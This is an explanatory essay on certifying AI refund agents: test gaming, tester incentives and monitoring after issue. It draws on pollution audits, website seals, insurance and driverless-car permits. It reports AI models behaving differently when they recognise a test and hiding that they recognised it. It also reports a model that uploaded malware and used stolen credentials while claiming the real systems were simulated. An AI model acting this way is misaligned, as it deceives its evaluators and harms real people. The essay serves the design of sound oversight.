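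Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test won't find every case where the model recognizes one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

One informal experiment suggests that the effect on behaviour can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If an unsafe refund agent's harmful errors fell in the same proportion during an examination, they would drop from 20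 per 1,000 to about 4. The agent would then pass the 200-request test 81% of the time, as often as the agent that had trained on 160 of the requests.

Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

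These two findings may not conflict. The sentence that peralice added told the model that the benchmark was about its behaviour, which gave away much of the objective. A refund agent that guesses the objective wrongly could do badly for a harmless reason. For instance, it might mistake a test of caution for a test of helpfulness and pay a doubtful claim that it would normally hand to staff. So a tester can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every score, because some agents' scores might need to be raised.

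### When an agent takes real life for a test

An agent can also mistake real people and systems for part of a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents during hacking exercises. Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

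Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this severe.

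The British institute had a separate incident with the same model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reconstructions that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

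Certifiers should follow Järviniemi and colleagues' recommendation to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer whose agent leaks an address during the examination will be tempted to explain that the agent had identified the customer as invented. But the agent might also mistake a real customer called Jane Doe with order number 12345 for an invented one. These incidents came from hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so they don't show how often a refund agent would make this mistake.

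### What the defences cost

No single defence covers every kind of gaming.

| Defence | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret requests, replaced regularly | Training on the test | Writing and checking new requests | A developer that hosts the agent can record them |
| Limits on attempts | Keeping the best of many results | Delay for developers who have fixed a fault | Developers can practise on an imitation |
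| Checking the deployed version | Special versions for the test | Repeating part of the test on the product as sold | Small differences are hard to detect |
| A separate grader that the agent can't reach | Marks without work | Redesigning the test software | Some faults will remain |
| Replay of recent real cases | Leaks and test awareness | Removing personal data and rechecking staff decisions | Past customers can't answer new questions |
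| Unannounced tests in live use | Test awareness and special versions | Staff time and ordinary purchases | Too few trials to measure rare harm |

OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, but admits that they take a lot of resources. Even these tests stop being secret when a tester sends them to an agent on the developer's own servers. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts in Chatbot Arena with one version and 19.4% with three. Each extra attempt therefore gives the developer another chance to pass and more questions to practise on.

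Replacing requests also makes results from different rounds harder to compare, because the new requests may be easier. Keeping some old requests in each round lets the tester adjust for this and helps detect leaks. If earlier agents found the old and new requests equally hard, but a new agent gets 95% of 500 old ones right and 90% of 500 new ones, the gap is about three standard errors and is worth investigating.

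Limiting the number of attempts is probably the cheapest defence. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and limiting developers to, for example, three versions at a time. A certificate could likewise state how many attempts the developer made. A tester who wants to allow five attempts can demand stronger evidence on each. If each attempt is held to 99% confidence, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the allowed limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing at least one of the five. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, each attempt would then need 4,603 trials without an error, instead of the 2,995 needed at 95% confidence. A developer could still register a second company to get more attempts, so the tester should count attempts by agent and owner.

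The tester also needs to check that the agent on sale is the version that was examined. If the tester has the agent's files, it can compute a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the files do, and anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of the version on sale. Many agents depend on a model that another company hosts, so the tester has no files to check. The tester could instead buy the agent through a shop's account and repeat a few hundred of the test requests. That would easily reveal a drop from 30% to 10% in the share of cases the agent hands to staff, but detecting a rise from 1 harmful error per 1,000 requests to 3 would take thousands of requests.

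Wang and colleagues had an AI agent repair the tests they had broken. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but their search tool found new ones when they ran it again. The repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half in only four tests. After three rounds of repair, that share was below 10% in all four and zero in two of them. The other tests had flaws in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader together. For the refund agent, the grader should run on a separate machine and read the payment system's own log.

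A tester can replay last month's customer requests, which are less likely to be in the agent's training data and look real because they are real. An outside tester may not have these records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public collections of conversations could be used instead. Such conversations probably wouldn't be enough to test a refund agent, because the tester also needs the shop's orders and payments. It would be simpler to require shops that use certified agents to supply a sample of cases with the personal details removed.

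**Unannounced tests.** The tester opens ordinary accounts at a shop, buys some shirts and asks for refunds without telling the shop or the developer when. The shop can consent in advance. To test whether the agent confuses customers with the same name, the tester can create two customers called Maria Lopez, so that no real person's address is at risk.

With 150 such requests, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful error from an agent that makes 20 per 1,000 requests. An agent that makes 1 per 1,000 still has a 14% chance of making at least one, so a single error should lead to more tests before anyone withdraws the certificate. Unannounced tests also measure gaming if the tester uses the same kinds of request as in the examination. An agent that does much worse on the unannounced tests has probably gained its certificate through one of these routes, even if the tester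 can't tell which.

For a scheme that certifies refund agents, a sensible minimum would be fresh test requests, a published count of attempts, a separate grader and a modest number of unannounced purchases. Together, these would catch the large effects in the hundred-agent example. They wouldn't help if the tester fabricated evidence, and they don't replace ordinary monitoring of agents in use.

### Secret questions and the right to contest a result

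A developer that fails may lose most of its sales, so it has a fair claim to know why. The test itself may also be at fault. OpenAI had at least six engineers check each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). Some graders rejected correct solutions because of details that the problem never specified, and others checked for features it never asked for. Because OpenAI chose problems its model often failed, the share of faulty problems in the whole test is probably lower. But these 82 alone make up 16% of the test's 500 problems, even though three experts had reviewed each problem before the test came out.

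The refund test could easily contain a similar fault. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its policy doesn't make clear whether the period starts at purchase or delivery. The tester counts from purchase and the agent counts from delivery, so the tester records a wrongful refund. The developer can point out the ambiguity only if it sees the request, but then it can also train the agent on that request. It could even deliberately submit a poor agent to collect as many requests as possible.

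A developer only needs to see the requests that its agent failed, which reduces this conflict. An agent that narrowly fails the 200-request test has made two harmful errors. The tester can show the developer both requests, retire them and write two new ones. If an agent fails 80 requests, the tester can show ten. If the developer successfully appealed all ten, that would suggest the test is faulty, and the tester could then show more.

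Some tests, such as a long simulated fraud with several impostors, are too expensive to retire after one appeal. An independent reviewer could examine the record in confidence and decide whether the marking was right. That protects the test, but the developer has to accept a decision without seeing the evidence. This procedure would be fairest if it were used rarely and the developer could submit its own interpretation of the rules first.

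The marking rules can be public. If developers know that any email to an address not on the order counts as a harmful error, they can build agents that never send one, which is what the certifier wants. When an appeal succeeds, the tester should correct the marking for every agent that received the same request. That could include withdrawing the certificate of an agent that passed only because of the mistake.

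## Choosing who tests and who pays

The defences against gaming depend on a tester who wants to catch unsafe agents, but the developer usually chooses and pays the tester. In a hypothetical case, a tester charges $40,000 a year, and a developer whose refund agent passes stays for five years. The tester earns $200,000 if the agent passes, but may earn only the first $40,000 if it fails. If the agent later sends refunds to the wrong people, the shop and its customers bear the loss.

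A tester can respond to this without lying. It can pick easier requests, accept the developer's excuse for a doubtful error, or stop looking for errors once it has enough material for a report.

An honest tester can't fix the problem alone, because developers can go to another tester. In the example with 100 agents, the tester certified 66.5 safe agents and 6 unsafe ones. Suppose the 27.5 that failed all try a second tester, who passes 95% of safe agents but also 70% of unsafe ones. If the two results are independent, the second tester certifies another 3.3 safe agents and 16.8 unsafe ones. About a quarter of all certified agents are then unsafe, up from 8.3%. Five in six of the agents the second tester certified are unsafe, but the retailer can't tell which tester certified an agent if both issue the same badge.

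### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether different rules would help comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and reported to the state regulator. To prevent cheating, the scheme already required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm could also lose the right to audit for filing a false report. But plants paid an average of only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

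*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers chose about half the plants at random, assigned each an auditor by lot, and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

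The other plants kept the old system, but near the end the colleges measured pollution at a sample of them too. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

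The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of it, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

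The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with less than 10% when a plant was just over the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An accurate certificate for a refund agent would likewise do little if shops ignored it.

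Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that the bonus for accuracy had an effect, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The state extended the reforms. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat since 2015.

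Repeating a measurement is easier with agents than with factories, whose emissions vary from day to day. But Gujarat's auditors had to measure a fixed list of pollutants, while an agent's tester also chooses which requests to give the agent. A second tester that reuses those requests will catch invented results but not a test that was too easy, so it should write its own requests. A voluntary scheme also lacks Gujarat's power to shut down a plant that refused an audit, so a developer who is assigned a strict tester can leave.

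### Website seals and the applicants they attracted

A voluntary certificate may also appeal most to developers of unsafe agents. Suppose there are 700 safe refund agents on the market and 300 unsafe ones. Well-known developers, whose agents are mostly safe, see little need for a certificate, so only 20% of safe agents apply, compared with 60% of unsafe ones. A lenient test that passes 95% of safe agents and 70% of unsafe ones certifies 133 safe agents and 126 unsafe ones. Nearly half of the certified agents are then unsafe, compared with 23% of the uncertified ones, so a shop would be safer choosing an agent without the certificate.

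With the same applicants, a test that passes only 20% of unsafe agents certifies 36 of them. Then 21% of certified agents are unsafe, compared with 32% of the rest, so the certificate is useful again. A developer with an unsafe agent would also have less reason to apply, since the agent would probably fail.

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites in the 2000s, seems to have resembled the lenient case. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without a seal, using data from the company SiteAdvisor on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave a new email address to each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without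 one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own descriptions of what they did. According to Edelman, it revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

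TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants didn't earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. That may be true, but a tester can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a worse group than the one that never applied. TRUSTe had a better defence available. Its rules dealt with privacy promises and set no limit on junk mail or spyware, so a site could keep every promise and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The seal may have been accurate about what it covered and still a poor guide to what users cared about. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

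Edelman suggests that buyers are slow to learn that such a seal is worthless, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This comparison is rough because it judges the early members by how they behaved years later. Still, if the first holders of a new AI certificate are trustworthy, that is little evidence that its holders in five years will be.

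Who paid can't be the whole explanation. BBBOnline, a competing privacy seal, also charged the sites it certified, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. It checked applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. With only three bad sites, though, its advantage over unsealed sites could be chance, and among more complex sites the estimate favoured the unsealed ones. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnline built up a backlog. It issued 631 certificates in all before closing the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe, whose test was weaker, had about two and a half times as many members in January 2006.

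### The allegations against Delve

A more recent case involves Delve, a start-up founded in 2023. It sells software that automates preparation for audits such as SOC 2, a standard report on a supplier's internal controls that software companies show their customers as evidence of security. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve of faking compliance. According to Sherry, a reporter for the business magazine *Inc.*, the author alleged that Delve had produced fraudulent audit reports, invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and deceived hundreds of clients. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes the author as a former client.

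The allegations also covered the audits. Infinity Compliance (2026) describes a leaked spreadsheet of several hundred draft reports that independent auditors may not have properly examined. Analytics Drift, a technology newsletter, reports the claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical.

Delve denies the allegations. It says it isn't an auditor and has never signed an audit report, and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. By April, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had parted ways with it, which was a business decision and not a finding of fraud.

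Even if the 99.8% figure is right, it doesn't prove fraud by itself. Reports on the same standard share a lot of wording, so it matters whether the identical passages included the tests and their results. Delve's defence, if true, also raises a problem for any scheme that separates preparing evidence from approving it. The preparer may expect the auditor to check the client's system, while the auditor relies on what the preparer supplies, so perhaps nobody checks it.

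The certified developer may not know this either, and could buy a certificate in good faith and pass it on to the retailer. The retailer can best protect itself by asking for something hard to produce from a template, such as the complete logs of 20 test requests that the retailer picks from a numbered list.

### When the tester also sells the insurance

AIUC combines more of these roles than TRUSTe did. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The developer chooses which accredited auditor examines its documents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

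Some direct evidence comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes a claim. In an interview for Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist describes the certificate and the insurance as two products that build confidence between agent companies and their customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues more generally that once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits financially from any further reduction in risk, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and monitor how people drive.

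The reply would be convincing if the insurer paid for most of the harm. An unsafe refund agent that handles a million requests a year and makes 20,000 harmful errors, at an average cost of $50 each, would cause $1 million of harm a year. No insurer would accept losses on that scale for a $40,000 certification fee.

But most of that harm may never lead to a claim. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and people whose addresses went to a stranger may never find out. If the policy covers only losses above $10,000 per incident, the insurer pays nothing for a $50 error, even if the agent makes 20,000 of them.

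Large losses can exceed the policy's limit. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss and the policy pays at most $5 million, the expected harm is $1 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $50,000. The insurer therefore has about a twentieth of the incentive to prevent the loss that it would have if it covered the full amount. The incentive is weaker still if the tester sells the policy but another insurer carries most of the risk, so a buyer should ask who pays the claims.

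Claims also have to be frequent enough to correct mistakes. If AIUC insured 50 agents and expected each to have a 2% chance of a claim in a year, it would expect one claim. If the true risk were twice as high, it would still have a 40% chance of seeing one claim or none. It could collect certification fees for years before learning that its tests were too easy. (All the policy figures here are invented.)

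The market for insuring AI agents is still young. Fortune quoted Kvist in July 2025 as saying that such insurance would be mainstream in a few years. According to Agent Insured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*, the first live policy backed by AIUC-1 began in February 2026. When a developer buys the certificate without a policy, a failure does some damage to AIUC's reputation but doesn't cost it any insurance money.

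The founders' case is strongest on pricing. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, reports favourably that AIUC prices its insurance on the audit. An insurer that does this needs accurate results, since it will lose money if it charges too little to cover unsafe agents. But accurate testing doesn't require a strict pass mark, because the insurer can certify a risky agent and charge a higher premium. In that case the retailer would learn much more from the premium than from the certificate, so it should ask what the developer pays per $1 million of cover and what the policy excludes.

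It would be better evidence if other insurers, which earn nothing from AIUC-1, charged less to cover certified agents, because they would be risking their own money on the certificate predicting fewer claims.

AIUC now accredits AIUC-1's auditors on its own authority, so giving an outside body real power over them would answer part of the criticism. It wouldn't change who chooses the auditor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, but the audited company still picks its own auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors who compete by promising "fast and easy" work have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

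### Designs that change the incentives

Current proposals for regulating AI mostly let developers choose their own testers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several American schemes in which a government licenses private organisations to verify developers' safety. They include the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, and a pilot in Connecticut with up to five such organisations. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier. The article proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on each assessment.

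Insurers have more influence when nobody can operate without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost that cover, Iran's exports fell sharply. But compulsory insurance wouldn't close the gaps in the refund example, because an insurer would still have little reason to care about harm it doesn't pay for.

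If 100 developers a year each pay $40,000 into a common fund, the fund can pay testers the same amount for a pass as for a fail. Re-testing 20 of the agents at the same price adds $800,000, or $8,000 per developer. The fund achieves little if developers still choose their testers, because the lenient ones will get most of the work. Assigning testers at random prevents this, but the fee must still cover the cost of proper testing, since an underpaid tester will test less thoroughly for any client.

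Random assignment has drawbacks. A tester may need weeks to understand a complicated agent, and that effort is wasted if a different tester takes over the next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time in such cases. Random assignment also requires several competent testers, and a new field may have only two or three. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a group that campaigns for private verifiers, treats the choice between a single verifier and a competitive market as an open question. Having a single tester would prevent shopping around, but buyers would have no other tester to compare it with.

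Random assignment makes published failure rates much more useful. TRUSTe's 12% was hard to interpret because nobody knew how bad its applicants were. If a lottery gives each of several testers 50 agents, they all get a similar mix. If one tester then passes 48 of its 50 while the others pass about 73%, the gap is more than three standard errors, and the scheme has good reason to check that tester's work. Without the lottery, that tester could claim that it attracts better developers.

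Re-testing even a small sample of reports works against invented results. If a tester fabricates 10 reports and the scheme re-tests 20% of all reports at random, it has an 89% chance of re-testing at least one of the ten. A tester should lose future work if a re-test contradicts their report. Gujarat's bonus rewarded agreement with the second measurement, which is better than paying for failures, because a tester paid for each failure would soon start rejecting safe agents.

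Making testers liable for careless certificates would help people who suffer losses, and Edelman recommends it. Both website seals disclaimed responsibility, and TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certification. But a small testing firm can't pay for a $100 million loss, and a shop would have to prove that the tester was careless, not just that the agent failed. Fear of lawsuits might also lead testers to refuse unusual agents or write certificates so narrow that they cover almost nothing. Edelman's more modest suggestion, publishing complaints about certified sites, would be cheap to apply to agents.

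Government testers don't need to keep developers happy, but they have limited staff and can do poor work too. Gujarat's High Court created the private audits in 1996 because the state's inspections seemed to have failed. A public institute or a university may do more good as the second tester. It would have to examine only 20 agents a year instead of 100, and like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, it wouldn't compete for the developers' business.

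## Following certified agents after issue and checking the prediction

Even an honest tester examines the refund agent only as it is on the day of the test. Someone still has to notice when the certificate no longer applies to the agent, and to check whether the certificate predicted safe performance.

### What makes a certificate go stale

Some changes leave a record because somebody made them on purpose, such as a new model version, a new sentence in the instructions or a new tool. Others change the agent's error rate even though its software is the same as when it passed. For example, the shop starts advertising to students, and many of its customers now share accounts with their flatmates, or a fraudster posts a message on a forum that persuades refund agents to treat a delivered parcel as lost.

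Zhao considers a certification process that takes years untenable for software that changes every week, or even every day. In Zhao's proposal, each piece of safety evidence carries the test conditions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the version tested, so a developer can't pass off evidence about version 3.2 as evidence about version 3.3.

A scheme still has to specify which changes require new approval. In California, a company with a driverless car permit needs fresh approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it does any of seven things: change the car's level of automation, use a new type of road, enter a new area, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, add a vehicle model, change the days or hours of operation, or drop a restriction in the existing permit. To get approval, it must submit an updated safety case and test the cars for 25,000 miles,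 half of what a first permit requires.

Software updates aren't on the list. A company can replace the program that drives the car without applying for an amendment, as long as the update doesn't bring about one of the seven changes. For the refund agent, that would be a serious gap, because a new model can change how the agent handles every kind of request. The certifier could use rules like these instead. (They are invented, and they assume the scope statement from earlier.)

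| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| New logo or shop name; a spending limit lowered within the tested range | Notice within ten working days |
| Rewritten returns policy | Partial retest on the rules that changed |
| New language | Partial retest in that language, including impostors |
| New tool that can move money or reveal customer data | Partial retest of fraud, privacy and spending limits before anyone switches it on |
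| New model version | Full recertification, unless an approved plan covers it |
| Removal of the payment limit or of the hand-over to staff | Full recertification |
| New attack on any refund agent | The tester adds it to the examination and tries it on every certified agent within two weeks |

A new model needs the full examination because nobody can tell in advance how its behavior has changed. For example, a version that is better at spotting impostors may be worse at telling apart two customers with the same name.

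### Approving updates in advance

Developers might put off repairs if every update had to wait for an outside tester. US law avoids this delay for some changes to medical devices. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer with an approved device doesn't need to file a supplemental application for a change that follows a plan the regulator has already approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to write such plans for AI software in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks.

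A plan for the refund agent might let the developer move to a newer version of the same model if the new version makes no more than six harmful errors in 1,000 fresh requests, hands over about the same share of cases to staff, and keeps the same tools and limits. The developer would run the test, send the logs to the tester and release the update the same day. The plan would not cover adding a tool for store credit.

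Small changes can still add up. If each version's error rate may be 10% higher than the last one's, ten updates can multiply the error rate by 2.6 (1.1^10) without breaking the rule. The device law guards against a similar problem. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the U.S. Code lets them compare the new one only with the version the regulator cleared before those changes. A certifier could likewise compare every update of the refund agent with the version that took the full examination.

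Advance approval also means developers grade their own agents, which brings back the incentive problem. The tester should therefore repeat a random sample of the developers' tests with its own requests.

### Retesting by date or by change

AIUC-1 requires tests at least every three months. Suppose a developer releases an update at a random point between two quarterly tests, and it raises the refund agent's harmful errors from 1 to 20 per 1,000 requests. The next test is six and a half weeks away on average. In that time, an agent that handles a million requests a year will process 125,000 and make about 2,400 extra harmful errors. Testing the update before release would probably have prevented nearly all of them.

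But a test triggered by change only happens if somebody reports the change, and the company that hosts the model may alter it without telling the developer. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes a technical remedy called TRACE, an open specification for records that show which software an agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. Special hardware authenticates each record, so the operator can't easily forge it. A certifier could compare these records with the scope statement and find an unreported tool within hours. However, the records wouldn't show whether the agent paid the right Maria Lopez. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, also sells the kind of secure computing that TRACE relies on.

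Retests on fixed dates cover what change reports miss, such as new attacks and new kinds of customer. They also catch agents that passed by luck. On the 200-request test that allows one error, an agent that makes 20 harmful errors per 1,000 requests has a 9% chance of passing once and a 0.8% chance of passing twice, if the requests are new each time. But a safe agent fails the same test 1.7% of the time, so about 7% of safe agents would fail at least one of four quarterly tests. An agent that fails a retest should therefore get a longer test before it loses its certificate.

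A sensible scheme would both test changes before release and run a small test every quarter, built mostly from attacks and complaints that have appeared since the previous test.

### What to count, and who counts it

Between tests, the best evidence is what the agent does at work, but raw incident counts can mislead. For example, researchers at IIHS, an American road safety institute that insurers fund, used federal reports for 2021–2024 to identify 89 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles and 50 involving Cruise's that a person would probably have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo publishes its driverless mileage but Cruise didn't, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often Cruise's cars crashed.

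The definition of an incident matters just as much. Until an amendment in 2025, a driverless car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to have reported. Comparing the raw count with police figures for human drivers would have made the driverless cars look more than four times as dangerous as they were.

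For the refund agent, a certifier would need at least the following.

| What to count | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every request, including those the agent passed to staff | The shop's logs, automatically |
| Harmful errors | A refund to the wrong customer | Log searches, complaints and a random audit |
| Near misses | The payment tool blocks a refund to another card | The tool's log, automatically |
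| Human corrections | Staff cancel a refund that the agent proposed | Staff, with a reason |
| Changes | A new model version or tool | The developer and the shop |

Near misses are more common than harm, so they give an earlier warning. If the payment tool blocks 40 refunds to strangers' cards in a month, no shop or customer has lost money, but impostors have fooled the agent 40 times. California collects similar data on driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking among the new measures. Companies with a deployment permit must also report their mileage every quarter, and must say so if no car broke down or got stuck.

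A developer or a shop has little reason to search hard for errors that would embarrass it. Under the California DMV's rules, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, and the company must forward it to the department within 72 hours. Some reports therefore come from people with no stake in the company. For a refund agent, they would come from customers who complain.

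A random audit would show how many harmful errors customers don't complain about. Suppose an auditor carefully checks 5,000 refunds and finds 10 harmful errors, only 2 of which had drawn complaints. The true number of errors would then be roughly five times the number of complaints, though a ratio based on only 10 errors is very uncertain. Without a common audit, a shop that checks its refunds would report five times as many errors as an equally good shop that waits for complaints, which would give it a reason to stop checking. The scheme should pay for the audits and run them the same way everywhere.

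### Narrowing, suspending and withdrawing

A certifier whose only penalty is withdrawing the certificate may hesitate to use it. California's department can instead limit the number of cars, the areas, the types of road, the weather or the hours, or require a person in the car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company misrepresented their safety, or if they have automated functions that the company didn't disclose. The company can then have a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the order stays in force in the meantime. A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

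A refund scheme could follow the same pattern. If the errors occur only in Spanish, the certifier removes Spanish from the scope. It suspends the certificate if the agent in use doesn't match the scope statement or makes too many harmful errors. It withdraws the certificate if the developer hid errors or submitted a special version for the examination, or if a suspended agent fails its retest.

The error count that triggers suspension should allow for bad luck. An agent that averages the maximum allowed rate of 1 harmful error per 1,000 requests makes 10 errors in 10,000 requests on average, and has only about a 1 in 290 chance of making 20 or more, so 20 would be a reasonable trigger. An agent that makes 20 errors per 1,000 requests would reach it after about 1,000 requests, or roughly nine hours at a million requests a year. If the shop finds only a fifth of the errors, this would take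 nearly two days. A single leak of the customer database should be enough for suspension.

Suspending the agent would suddenly leave staff with 2,700 requests a day to answer. It would often be enough to require staff to approve each payment, much as California can require a driver in a self-driving car, and this would keep the service running.

### What the driverless permits predicted

Waymo's permit in California comes closest to a full trial of these ideas. It is a licence rather than a voluntary certificate, but it covers a defined task under stated conditions, and Waymo has a very long record of use.

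Waymo's permit covers only certain places, road types and vehicles. On November 21, 2025, the motor vehicle department approved an expansion to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, and a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo then needed a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. It filed the plan in January, and the commission approved it in August, almost nine months after the first approval (CPUC, 2026). In that time, a company might have replaced the model behind a refund agent several times.

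Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

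The IIHS study supports this, finding 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. For all crashes that a person would report to the police, the reduction was 68%, but results varied a lot by city. Crashes fell 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but rose 4% in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and different years, and use different adjustments for where the cars drive, but they show how much a safety claim depends on the outcome measure.

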